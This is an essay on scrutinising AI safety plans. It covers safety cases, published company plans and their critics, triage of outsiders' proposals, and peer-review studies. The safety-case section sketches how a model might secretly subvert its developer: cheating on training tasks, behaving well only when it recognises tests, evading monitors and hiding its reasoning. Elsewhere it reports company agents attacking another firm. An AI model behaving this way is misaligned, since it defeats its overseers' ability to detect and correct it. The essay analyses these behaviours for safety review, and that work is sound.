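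A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular system and use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments for such claims into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The three-monitor plan is an argument from control.

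The author then splits the top claim into sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons why a step might fail. A real set of sub-claims comes from the pilot assessment that OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research in November 2026 to complement OpenAI's own safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. They would fit under a top claim such as "this model is not secretly working against its developer". The defeaters and requests below are illustrations.

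| Sub-claim | Possible defeater | What a reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Some training tasks gave high scores for cheating | The tasks on which scores rose suspiciously fast |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The model recognised the tests and behaved itself | Results from tests disguised as ordinary work |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | They did, and no monitor noticed | How many planted attempts the same monitors caught |
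| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The model learned to leave it out of its written reasoning | Whether any reward in training depended on that written reasoning |

Reviewers should also look for flaws in the connections between claims. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record from monitors that can't detect subversion is very weak evidence. All four claims could also be true while the top claim is false, for example if the model acts against its developer only when customers give it tools that the staff never gave it.

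Confidence in a case also falls as the case depends on more claims. If a case needs four claims to be true and a reader is 95% confident in each, the reader's confidence in the whole case could be as low as 80%, because the four 5% doubts can add up to 20%. With twenty such claims, confidence could be as low as zero, even though each claim looks convincing on its own.

In 2026, OpenAI encountered the kind of defeater that applies to the second claim, after it gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. These failures during use exposed a false step in an argument of the form "it passed our tests, so staff can use it". OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of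 actions before restoring limited use.

In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer writes that people who try to write a safety case notice problems such as failures that are too rare for tests to find. Suppose a model does something terrible once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that runs 10,000 test tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will happen about ten times a day.

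### When a tidy argument hides a false premise

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. He also concluded that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

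The main objection to safety cases is that somebody whose job is to argue for safety will tend to look for evidence on that side, and a neat structure can make a weak premise look settled. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the worry about motivated reasoning and gives the main reply, that writing the argument out forces researchers to confront their assumptions. Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking by the researchers who write them.

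Writing out a proposal can help an author find its flaws if they want to know whether the system is safe. It helps much less if they have already promised a launch date, so the remedy is to have someone else look for flaws.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

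*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, sets out OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. Once the case is complete, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all affected training.

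This is much better than asking the author to be impartial. But the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for the company, and a dissent that delays an important run is likely to make its writer unpopular. According to the same account, the guidelines also require OpenAI to show the case to its internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to check it. That helps, provided the auditors see the dissent as well as the finished case.

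In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praised the list as a good one to aim for, but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about the habit of enumerating risks, presumably because a list only includes risks that somebody thought of. He also wanted OpenAI to count an incident whenever a model attempts something it shouldn't, even if a safeguard stops it. He seems clearly right about this, because a blocked attempt is strong evidence against a claim that the model is trustworthy, and a company that counts only successful attempts would leave that evidence out.

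A harder problem is that honest developers may be unable to write a convincing case. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, a forum post about scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own aims), points out that it is much easier to be 80% confident that a system is safe than to be nearly certain in the 80% of situations where it is safe. It is harder still to write up the evidence so that others can audit it. Long adds that the engineers' first steps, such as drawing the boundary and listing the operating conditions, raise unsolved scientific questions when the system is a highly capable AI. Safety engineers also developed their methods for machines that don't try to deceive inspectors.

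One sensible response is to write safety cases early and publish their gaps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a programme to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), discussed in a later section, is a sketch of this type. It lists the research problems that researchers would have to solve before its argument could convince anyone. Readers can work on those problems now, before any company's launch date depends on the answer.

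### Company plans and their critics

In August 2022 OpenAI published "Our approach to alignment research". The plan was to train models with human feedback, then train models that help people judge other models' work, and eventually build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people.

OpenAI had written down the argument for its plan, so critics could respond to particular steps. The plan relied on the claim that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it. Critics accepted that judging is probably easier, but pointed out that experts already disagree about which alignment research has been useful, so experts might not recognise good work from an AI system.

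Critics also objected that an AI research assistant would speed up AI development in general, leaving less time to make it safe. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, had already conceded the risk, but thought machine-learning research would probably be automated anyway. The critics replied that this didn't explain why things would turn out well.

Their most useful complaint was probably that the plan never explained how OpenAI would know it had failed, which is the fourth part of the checkable form. A model that only appeared aligned could pass the same tests as an aligned one.

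Later that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, praised OpenAI for publishing its plan, although they disagreed with it. Their reason, which their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up on Yudkowsky's behalf, was that a written plan puts an organisation's crucial assumptions in one place. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans too, with sensitive parts blurred if necessary. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had one.

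A commenter doubted this and suspected that the companies did plenty of strategic thinking but had no agreed document. The difference hardly matters to a critic, since nobody outside the companies can check an unwritten plan.

In the post, MIRI also challenged readers to write their own critiques of OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares published one, so that they wouldn't simply follow the experts' lead. A reading group takes the same precaution when its members write their notes before the discussion starts.

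Anthropic has since published its "Core Views on AI Safety", in March 2023, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, which it has revised several times. Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and a long paper on its technical approach to safety in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all the policies it compared set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards proved inadequate.

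*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* puts the three companies' plans side by side. In the Anthropic policy it covers, the company promises to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to acceptable levels, which is close to promising a safety case. The companies have therefore largely met the challenge to publish, although there is no public evidence that the MIRI post caused any of this. The influence of legal pressure is easier to trace, because OpenAI (2026) describes its Frontier Governance Framework as explaining how its practices align with new requirements in California and the European Union.

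Critiques that changed a plan are harder to find. When OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* criticised its risk thresholds as too high and expressed hope that the finished version would lower them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits the revision to the company's own testing, "insights from external experts" and lessons from the field, but doesn't match any expert to any change. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz had welcomed the inclusion of persuasion among the tracked risks, but the revision moved it out of the framework.

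The same post contains the critique most likely to have worked. Mowshowitz wanted four separate groups to sign off on any risky deployment, each able to refuse, and the guidelines of September 2026 give several senior leaders a veto over training runs. But the post may not have led to this change, since vetoes are a common idea and the guidelines came nearly three years later. OpenAI also gives a different reason for its stricter safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new urgency to the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's agents attacked another firm during a test, and to early evidence of its next model's hacking abilities.

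Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees told top executives the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives ignored them, and the safeguards changed only after an attack on another company months later. These critics had inside knowledge and direct access to the people in charge, so a forum post seems unlikely to do better.

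Other critiques have not led to any visible change either. In 2025 OpenAI published a statement of its approach to safety and alignment. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research there, objected to the statement's account of the 2019 release of GPT-2. Mowshowitz challenged one of the statement's assumptions in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that competition would push people to remove humans from the loop as soon as those humans stopped being useful. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, resigned and called for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. In a Reuters report carried by The Business Times as *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, OpenAI said that it pauses training or holds models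 back when it needs to slow down.

The guidelines on safety cases could be a better test, because OpenAI asked for comments on them. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, noted that they covered reinforcement learning but not deployment. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at every stage from research to public release and listed safety cases among the company's new processes. Outside comments may have contributed to that, or OpenAI may have intended it all along.

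When a US federal agency proposes a regulation, it has to invite comments and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule, so anyone can look up an objection and see how the agency responded. An AI developer that revised its safety plan could easily do the same by publishing the objections it received and its response to each, including those it rejected.

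## Deciding what gets read, including work by outsiders

If a company openly invited objections to its safety plan and promised to answer them all, it could have to read hundreds. Organisers who can't read everything need triage, a quick first sorting that decides which submissions get a full reading. Triage is hardest on outsiders, people the readers don't know and whose employer, if they have one, the readers wouldn't recognise.

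### Why outsiders' work goes unread

Suppose a retired engineer emails an alignment researcher a 20-page plan for a "Harmonic Conscience Layer". The first eight pages define new terms, and on page 9 the layer turns out to be an ordinary monitor. On page 17 the engineer explains how his old industry tested whether two safety devices would fail together, which would be very useful to a company with three monitors. The researcher has eleven similar emails that week and stops reading at page 3, long before the useful part.

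This is a sensible decision, given what the researcher knows by page 3. Most such plans repeat an old idea, and the private vocabulary hides the repetition until the reader has translated it. Insiders also invent vocabulary, but they share it with each other. A doctoral student might have a supervisor who can vouch in a note that the plan is worth an hour, but the engineer doesn't know anybody who could do that.

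Language models have greatly increased the number of submissions to sort through. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) names AI tools as one cause of the increase in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold over those two years, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian-language news site. LessWrong's moderators have also seen more and more posts that look at least partly machine-written.

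These texts are also harder to sort. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, told Singh (2025) that an experienced moderator in a close-knit field could often judge a paper at a glance by whether its author seemed to know the literature. Now the abstract and individual paragraphs can look reasonable while the argument connecting them has enormous gaps, which a moderator finds only by following the logic. According to Ginsparg's figures, rejection rates have climbed sharply since 2023, mainly because of new submitters.

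This also hurts honest outsiders. Clear, careful prose used to be one of the few ways an unknown author could show they had put in some work, but now anyone can produce it in five minutes.

### How it looks from outside

Readers who can't trust the prose may look at the author's name instead. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) measured how much names affect reviews, using a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. They sent it to several hundred reviewers and varied which author's name, if any, appeared on it. When reviewers saw only the junior author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw only the laureate's. Those reviewers had the whole paper. Somebody deciding in ten minutes has less to go on besides the name, so the effect on triage could well be larger.

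Outsiders also complain that they can't tell what they did wrong. The newcomer who wrote *Issue with AI alignment* was willing to hear that the ideas were crazy, but wanted an explanation that made sense to a beginner. Posting on a personal blog was no substitute, because the point was to get feedback. The writer also wondered how many others had been rejected in the same way.

LessWrong publishes its rejected posts with moderators' comments. One new member, who wrote *A letter to the Editor*, went through them to learn the rules and was surprised by how many the moderators had rejected as AI-written or probably AI-written. The letter supports the rule against AI-written posts but raises concerns about edge cases. Writers can't easily disprove a suspicion that they used AI, and a new member has no earlier posts to point to.

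### One idea taken up and one ignored

Nobody knows how many good ideas AI safety loses at this stage, because unread ideas leave little trace and the documented cases are ones that somebody eventually read.

In August 2020 a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist posted on LessWrong about the logit lens, a method for looking inside GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 builds up its prediction of the next word over many layers. The logit lens turns the unfinished result after each layer into words, using the step that the model normally performs only at the end, so researchers can see how the prediction develops. Other researchers adopted the method. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues reported that it was unreliable on some models and published an improved version, the tuned lens.

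Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, had a harder time getting his work read. In 2014 he proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, a conjecture that specialists had failed to prove for decades. He typed the proof in Microsoft Word, which few mathematicians use for papers, and published it in an obscure journal. Natalie Wolchover (2017) reports in *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* that one expert, Bo'az Klartag, received three claimed proofs together, including Royen's. He checked one, found a mistake and set the other two aside for lack of time. Royen's proof became widely known only after two Polish mathematicians, Rafał Latała and Dariusz Matlak, rewrote it in a more familiar form.

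Royen's proof was short, and a specialist who read it saw almost at once that it was right. But until somebody opened it, it looked like all the earlier wrong ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a well-known list of signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong, and the first is that the authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting system. The logit lens post looked worth opening because its pictures showed the result and readers could run the method themselves on a public model. Its author, nostalgebraist, was also already familiar to many LessWrong readers, and so was less of an outsider than Royen, who needed an insider to translate his proof.

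### The entry rules now

LessWrong's moderators check a new user's first contribution before it goes live. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* forbids first-time writers to include any AI-written text. The newer rules in *New LessWrong editor* let established users include it in a marked block that names the model. They also need the block if a model has rewritten several sentences in a row, but not for light editing. Software scores the posts, and the site automatically rejects any above a threshold. People who don't write English fluently can write in their own language and have a model translate word for word.

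The moderators' reason is that readers should be able to ask an author why they are so confident of a claim. An author who let a model write the claim may find, when asked, that they are less confident than the text suggests.

That is a good reason, but the rule is easier on people with a reputation. One established author objected that it seemed to require marking several of their popular posts as AI-written. Moderators checked the four posts the author linked and said they were all fine. A first-time writer who worked the same way would be breaking the rules and would have no popular posts to cite in defence. One moderator said openly that they would trust AI-assisted writing mainly from people who had written, or obviously could write, several highly upvoted posts.

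The EA Forum tried asking authors to disclose their use of AI. Some people disclosed when they didn't need to, while low-effort machine-written posts opened with a claim that the author had edited them substantially. Since July 2026 the forum has been trying automatic labels based on a detector's score.

People who aren't members of the Alignment Forum can submit a post, which appears on LessWrong while they wait for a decision. The forum promises to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects the post.

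arXiv has several separate rules. Authors who are new to a subject section need an endorsement, which usually means that an established author there vouches for them. An email address from a recognised institution used to be enough for many people. Ginsparg watched his son ask a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe, and within five minutes it had produced a professional-looking paper with no technical content and advised registering with an institutional address. In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting the address on its own. The mathematics section, for instance, endorses people automatically only if they have an institutional address and have also claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*.

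Endorsers should check that a paper suits the section and that its author knows the basic facts of the field, but they don't have to check that the paper is correct. arXiv advises newcomers to ask someone they know personally, which many outsiders can't do, and warns them against emailing endorsers in bulk. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher asked for a provisional route that relied on arXiv's own reviewers. The researcher says arXiv answered that it could not make exceptions.

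In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) unless they had already passed peer review at a journal or conference (*Attention Authors*, 2025). 404 Media quotes arXiv as complaining that it was getting hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule probably hinders AI safety more than most of computer science, because many safety proposals and critiques are arguments without experiments. For example, a careful ten-page paper on why three monitors would miss the same actions might have to pass peer review before arXiv would consider it.

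Two more arXiv rules limit volume and penalise carelessness. Since October 2026 each author may submit at most two papers a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to look at them too, but a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. An author who leaves clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risks a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports. These rules seem fairer to outsiders than endorsement is, because an engineer with one good idea can stay within the limit and can avoid a suspension by checking the references.

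The Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, began by inviting selected papers and planned to open to everyone in October 2026. Each submission must already be on arXiv or one of four other archives. Together with arXiv's rule, this could have left a position paper needing a journal to get onto arXiv and arXiv to get into the journal. The Journal avoids this by making exceptions for types of paper that an archive doesn't allow. It mentions no exception for authors who can't find an endorser, so they would have to use one of the other archives.

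The Journal has published a list of what its editors will normally desk-reject, or refuse without sending to reviewers:

- reports of what someone found inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of a model's abilities or tendencies that bring no advance in theory
- benchmarks and datasets
- training techniques with little justification beyond their scores
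- attacks and defences that ignore theory
- agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

Much useful safety research is on that list, so a rejection may only mean that the work belongs elsewhere. The Journal does want counterexamples and refutations of published results. Page 17 of the engineer's plan could qualify if he turned it into a precise argument about when monitors fail together, but the Harmonic Conscience Layer almost certainly wouldn't.

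Jess Riedel, who helped compile the 2020 database and is now a managing editor of the Alignment Journal, expects its editors to manage desk rejection by hand at first. Riedel cites *Quantum*, a physics journal that charges about $700 and waives the fee for almost anyone who asks. As far as he knows, desk rejection has been enough to keep it from being overrun by submissions. But *Quantum* takes papers already on arXiv, so arXiv's moderators have removed some of the worst submissions before its editors see them. The Alignment Journal's preprint requirement should give it some of the same help.

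### The arithmetic of a quick screen

Suppose 510 proposals arrive, of which 10 are valuable. At eight hours each, reviewing them all would take 4,080 hours, or about two years of one person's working time. Suppose instead that an expert first screens each proposal for ten minutes, and passes 80% of the valuable ones and 5% of the rest. Then 8 valuable proposals and 25 others, 33 in total, get the eight-hour review. Screening takes 85 hours and reviewing takes 264, for a total of 349 hours, but two valuable proposals never get a full review.

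In general, with *V* valuable proposals and *J* others, the time needed is

(*V* + *J*)*t* + *T*(*sV* + *fJ*),

where *t* is the time for a screen, *T* is the time for a full review, and *s* and *f* are the shares of valuable and other proposals that pass.

Each extra worthless proposal takes an average of 34 minutes to assess, made up of 10 minutes for the screen and 24 for its one-in-twenty chance of getting an eight-hour review. Another 500 worthless proposals would raise the total to 632 hours. Fluent machine-written prose could add even more time by making the screen less accurate. If 15% of the worthless proposals passed instead of 5%, the original 510 proposals would take 749 hours.

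The organisers could also reconsider the 477 rejected proposals. A new reader could spend ten minutes on each, or authors could appeal. In the table, an appeal takes half an hour to read, and the reader passes 75% of the valuable proposals and 5% of the rest. Both of the valuable proposals that were rejected are among those appealed.

| Stage | Hours | Valuable proposals found, on average | Hours for each one found |
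|---|---|---|---|
| First screen and reviews | 349 | 8 | 44 |
| Second reader with independent judgement | 282 more | 1.6 | 176 |
| Second reader with similar tastes, who rescues only a fifth of the valuable ones | 273 more | 0.4 | 682 |
| Appeals from 100 authors | 101 more | 1.5 | 67 |
| Appeals from all 477 authors | 441 more | 1.5 | 294 |

A second reading is worthwhile if a valuable proposal is worth more than the hours in the last column. *An Alignment Journal* puts the cost of producing a typical research paper in the US at $50,000 to $200,000. If an expert's hour costs $100, an independent second reader finds a valuable proposal for about $17,600, which looks cheap by comparison, while a second reader with tastes similar to the first's finds one for about $68,000. Two readers who both give up at unfamiliar vocabulary tend to miss the same proposals, so the second reader should come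 from a different background. A reliability engineer, for example, might well have reached page 17.

Appeals are the best use of organisers' time as long as most people with weak proposals don't appeal. Language models threaten this as well, because they make a persuasive appeal easy to write. Organisers could limit each author to one appeal a year, with at most a hundred words to answer the stated reason for rejection. They would then have to give a reason for every rejection. At a minute each, writing a one-sentence reason for all 477 would take about eight hours, which seems well worth it. arXiv gives no feedback with its decisions on appeals, and sometimes requires a conventional publication before it will consider one. That saves moderators' time but doesn't help people who are struggling to get published.

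All of this depends on the 80% figure, which is a guess. No one seems to have measured it for AI safety. An organiser could do so by adding 20 proposals of known value to the pile, reworded and under unknown names, and counting how many pass. This would take the screener less than four hours. If 16 passed, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but the organiser would know more than any organiser does now. Giving a full review to 25 randomly chosen rejected proposals instead would take 200 hours and have only about a 10% chance of including either of the two valuable ones.

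### Should newcomers break something first?

Cryptographers have dealt with hopeful amateurs for much longer. In 1998 Bruce Schneier, who had designed several ciphers (methods of encryption), addressed them in *Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer*. He pointed out that anyone can invent a cipher that they can't break themselves, so an inventor's failure to break their own cipher is almost no evidence that it is secure, unless they have a record of breaking other people's. Schneier therefore told amateurs to practise on ciphers that experts had already broken, without looking at the answers, then break new ones and publish the results, and only then offer their own designs.

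He also passed on a story about a cryptographer visited by an amateur who patched his cipher every time the cryptographer broke it. Eventually the cryptographer gave him three envelopes, each containing a different attack. He told the amateur to open one and come back only after finding the other two himself, but the amateur never returned.

The same reasoning applies to AI safety, where it's easy to write a plan whose flaws you can't see, and many experts have. Beginners could practise by writing objections to OpenAI's 2022 plan or to one of the eleven proposals in Hubinger's overview, then comparing them with the published criticism. Critiques are also quicker to triage than proposals. An expert can read a two-paragraph critique in full in the ten minutes that screening takes, although checking a good one will take longer.

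However, proving that you've broken something is much harder in AI safety than in cryptography. Cryptographers can confirm that a secret message has been recovered, whoever recovered it. But experts may disagree for years about whether a training method would fail on a system nobody has built yet, so a newcomer's record of such critiques depends on whether insiders found them persuasive. That brings back much of the problem with credentials. Schneier's route works best where a critic can demonstrate the failure, for instance with a counterexample to a theorem or a harmful action that gets past a working monitor. Prize contests, which a later section covers, can give newcomers a chance to do this.

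His advice could also waste what some outsiders know. The engineer understands how safety devices fail together, and a year of practising on alignment proposals wouldn't make that knowledge more useful. Instead, he could drop the Harmonic Conscience Layer, find the company's three-monitor plan, and send two paragraphs explaining why the monitors will miss the same actions and how his old industry would have tested for it. That would take an afternoon, and the researcher who gave up on page 3 would probably read to the end.

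## How many flaws reviewers find

Once a proposal passes triage, the organiser has to decide how many people should review it. That depends on how many flaws a typical reviewer finds. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety proposals, but medical journals have measured it for reports of clinical trials by deliberately putting errors into a paper and counting how many the reviewers mention.

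### Errors planted in medical papers

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues (1998) put eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, was about to publish. They sent the altered paper to 420 reviewers, and 221 replied. On average, a reviewer mentioned two of the errors. Nobody mentioned more than five, and 16% mentioned none.

William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fake paper about a migraine drug for the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It had 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who replied missed two thirds of the major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

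The largest of these experiments tested just over 600 *BMJ* reviewers on three published papers, each with nine major and five minor errors added. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29%, 30% and 33%. They most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that the researchers hadn't really assigned patients to treatments at random. They were worse at noticing problems with a study's context, such as a weak justification for doing it.

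These numbers could understate what reviewers can do. A reviewer who has found two fatal errors has little reason to look for a third, and those who recommended rejection may well have stopped early. But real errors can be even harder to spot than planted ones. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 readers to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published heart study. The study contained 39, none of them planted, such as percentages that were impossible for a group of 200 patients. The average reader missed 95% of them, and 62% of readers found none.

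Half of those readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent about 20 minutes, so a careful specialist should do better. But the rewritten oversight plan contained the same kind of contradiction, about how long employees have to review each action, and many of its readers would probably miss it.

### Training, blinding and choosing reviewers

The *BMJ* experiment also tested training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers had a full day of teaching, another got a self-study package, and a third got no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared the groups on the other two papers.

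| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Second paper, 2–3 months after training | Third paper, about 6 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Day of teaching | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found on average almost one more error than untrained reviewers. By the third, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The trained reviewers' scores hadn't fallen, but the untrained reviewers had improved, perhaps through practice or because the third paper's errors were easier to see. Even the best group missed more than five of the nine errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 systematic review, pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, although the results varied a lot.

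Hiding the authors' names doesn't seem to help reviewers find errors either. Godlee and her colleagues randomly varied whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports, and every group found about two errors. In a smaller trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), reviews of anonymous manuscripts scored 3.5 out of 5 for quality, against 3.1 for the rest, but three larger studies later failed to find an improvement. Organisers still have a good reason to hide names, because a famous name can change the verdict, as it did in Huber's experiment with the Nobel laureate.

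Choosing the right reviewers looks more promising. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors reviewers found in the first *BMJ* paper. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had noticed or missed each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. So some reviewers were much better than others, or at least tried much harder. Editors can partly identify the better ones. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers whose past reviews the editors had rated highly reported about twice as many flaws in the invented paper. The number of papers a reviewer has published is a much weaker guide. In the study by Cole and colleagues, its correlation with the number of discrepancies found was only 0.13.

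Organisers should also watch for reviewers being less critical of positive results. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers each received one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment made no difference, and rated the identical methods higher in the version where it worked. If safety reviewers behave this way too, they will check a paper that reports a successful safeguard less carefully than one that reports a failure, even though a mistake in the first is the one that could get somebody hurt.

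### Two committees for the same paper

Reviewers also differ in what they conclude, and the NeurIPS machine-learning conference has twice measured how much. In 2014 its organisers randomly picked about 10% of submissions and had two separate committees review each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

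The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. This time the reviewers didn't know that a second committee had the same paper. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

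| The first committee's verdict | Chance that the second accepts | Chance if verdicts were random |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 49% | 23% |
| Reject | 15% | 23% |

A single acceptance therefore roughly doubles the chance that another committee would accept the same paper, but only to about one half. Someone who defends a safety method by saying that it "passed peer review at NeurIPS" is relying on a decision that different reviewers might easily have reversed.

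Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) tried to estimate how often two committees would disagree at another conference, ICLR, by fitting a statistical model to public review scores from 2017 to 2025 and simulating two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over time. The true figure could be higher, because when Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, leaving out withdrawn papers, it gave 21.9% where the real committees had disagreed on 26.6%.

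Much of the disagreement between reviewers is about opinion rather than flaws. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after allowing for harsh and generous markers, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores comes from opinions that the paper's other reviewers don't share. When the 2021 organisers asked senior committee members about the disputed papers, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers for what it considered a fatal flaw, although one committee had accepted them.

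If organisers average the scores, they can lose a flaw that only one reviewer found. Two reviewers who didn't check a proof and gave the paper 7 out of 10 may outvote one who found that the proof was broken and gave it 3. For a safety proposal, it makes more sense to collect every reported flaw and have a specialist check each one.

The committees agreed even less when flagging papers for ethical concerns. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Safety review is more like this task than like judging a paper's overall quality, because safety reviewers also have to imagine harm that the authors haven't described.

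### How many reviewers to ask

The planted-error trials suggest that one reviewer finds roughly 30% of the serious flaws. If reviewers miss flaws independently, *n* reviewers together find about 1 − 0.7^*n* of them.

That is too optimistic if some flaws are much harder to see than others. In the heart study, about 18% of readers noticed the most obvious discrepancy, and none of the 260 noticed that the paper implied a patient had an impossible negative score for heart failure. Suppose, as an extreme case, that no one on the panel can see a third of the flaws and each reviewer finds 45% of the rest. A single reviewer still finds 30% of all the flaws, but *n* reviewers find only ⅔ × (1 − 0.55^*n*) of them.

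| Reviewers | All flaws equally visible | A third of flaws invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% |
| 3 | 66% | 56% |
| 6 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |

The two columns start at the same number, so an average from a planted-error trial can't show which column is more accurate. In the right-hand column, going from three reviewers to six adds only nine percentage points, and the figure never exceeds 67%, however many reviewers there are.

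Reviewers from a different field may see flaws that the first group can't. Suppose that a third of a proposal's flaws are visible only to alignment researchers, a third only to reliability engineers, and a third to both, and that each reviewer finds 45% of the flaws they can see. Six alignment researchers would find 65% of all the flaws, while three alignment researchers and three engineers would find 88%. Replacing one member of a panel of three alignment researchers with an engineer would raise the share from 56% to 66%.

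The engineer doesn't have to be very good at finding flaws. With two alignment researchers already on the panel, an engineer who finds 21% of the flaws visible to engineers is as useful as a third researcher who finds 45% of those visible to researchers. With five researchers already there, 4% is enough to match a sixth. Real fields don't divide flaws into exact thirds, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on that split. The more people from one background have already read a proposal, the less another of them is likely to add.

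*Annals of Emergency Medicine* put this idea into practice in 1997, when it began sending each research article to one of two methodology and statistics reviewers as well as to the regular reviewers (Day, Schriger and colleagues, *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review*).

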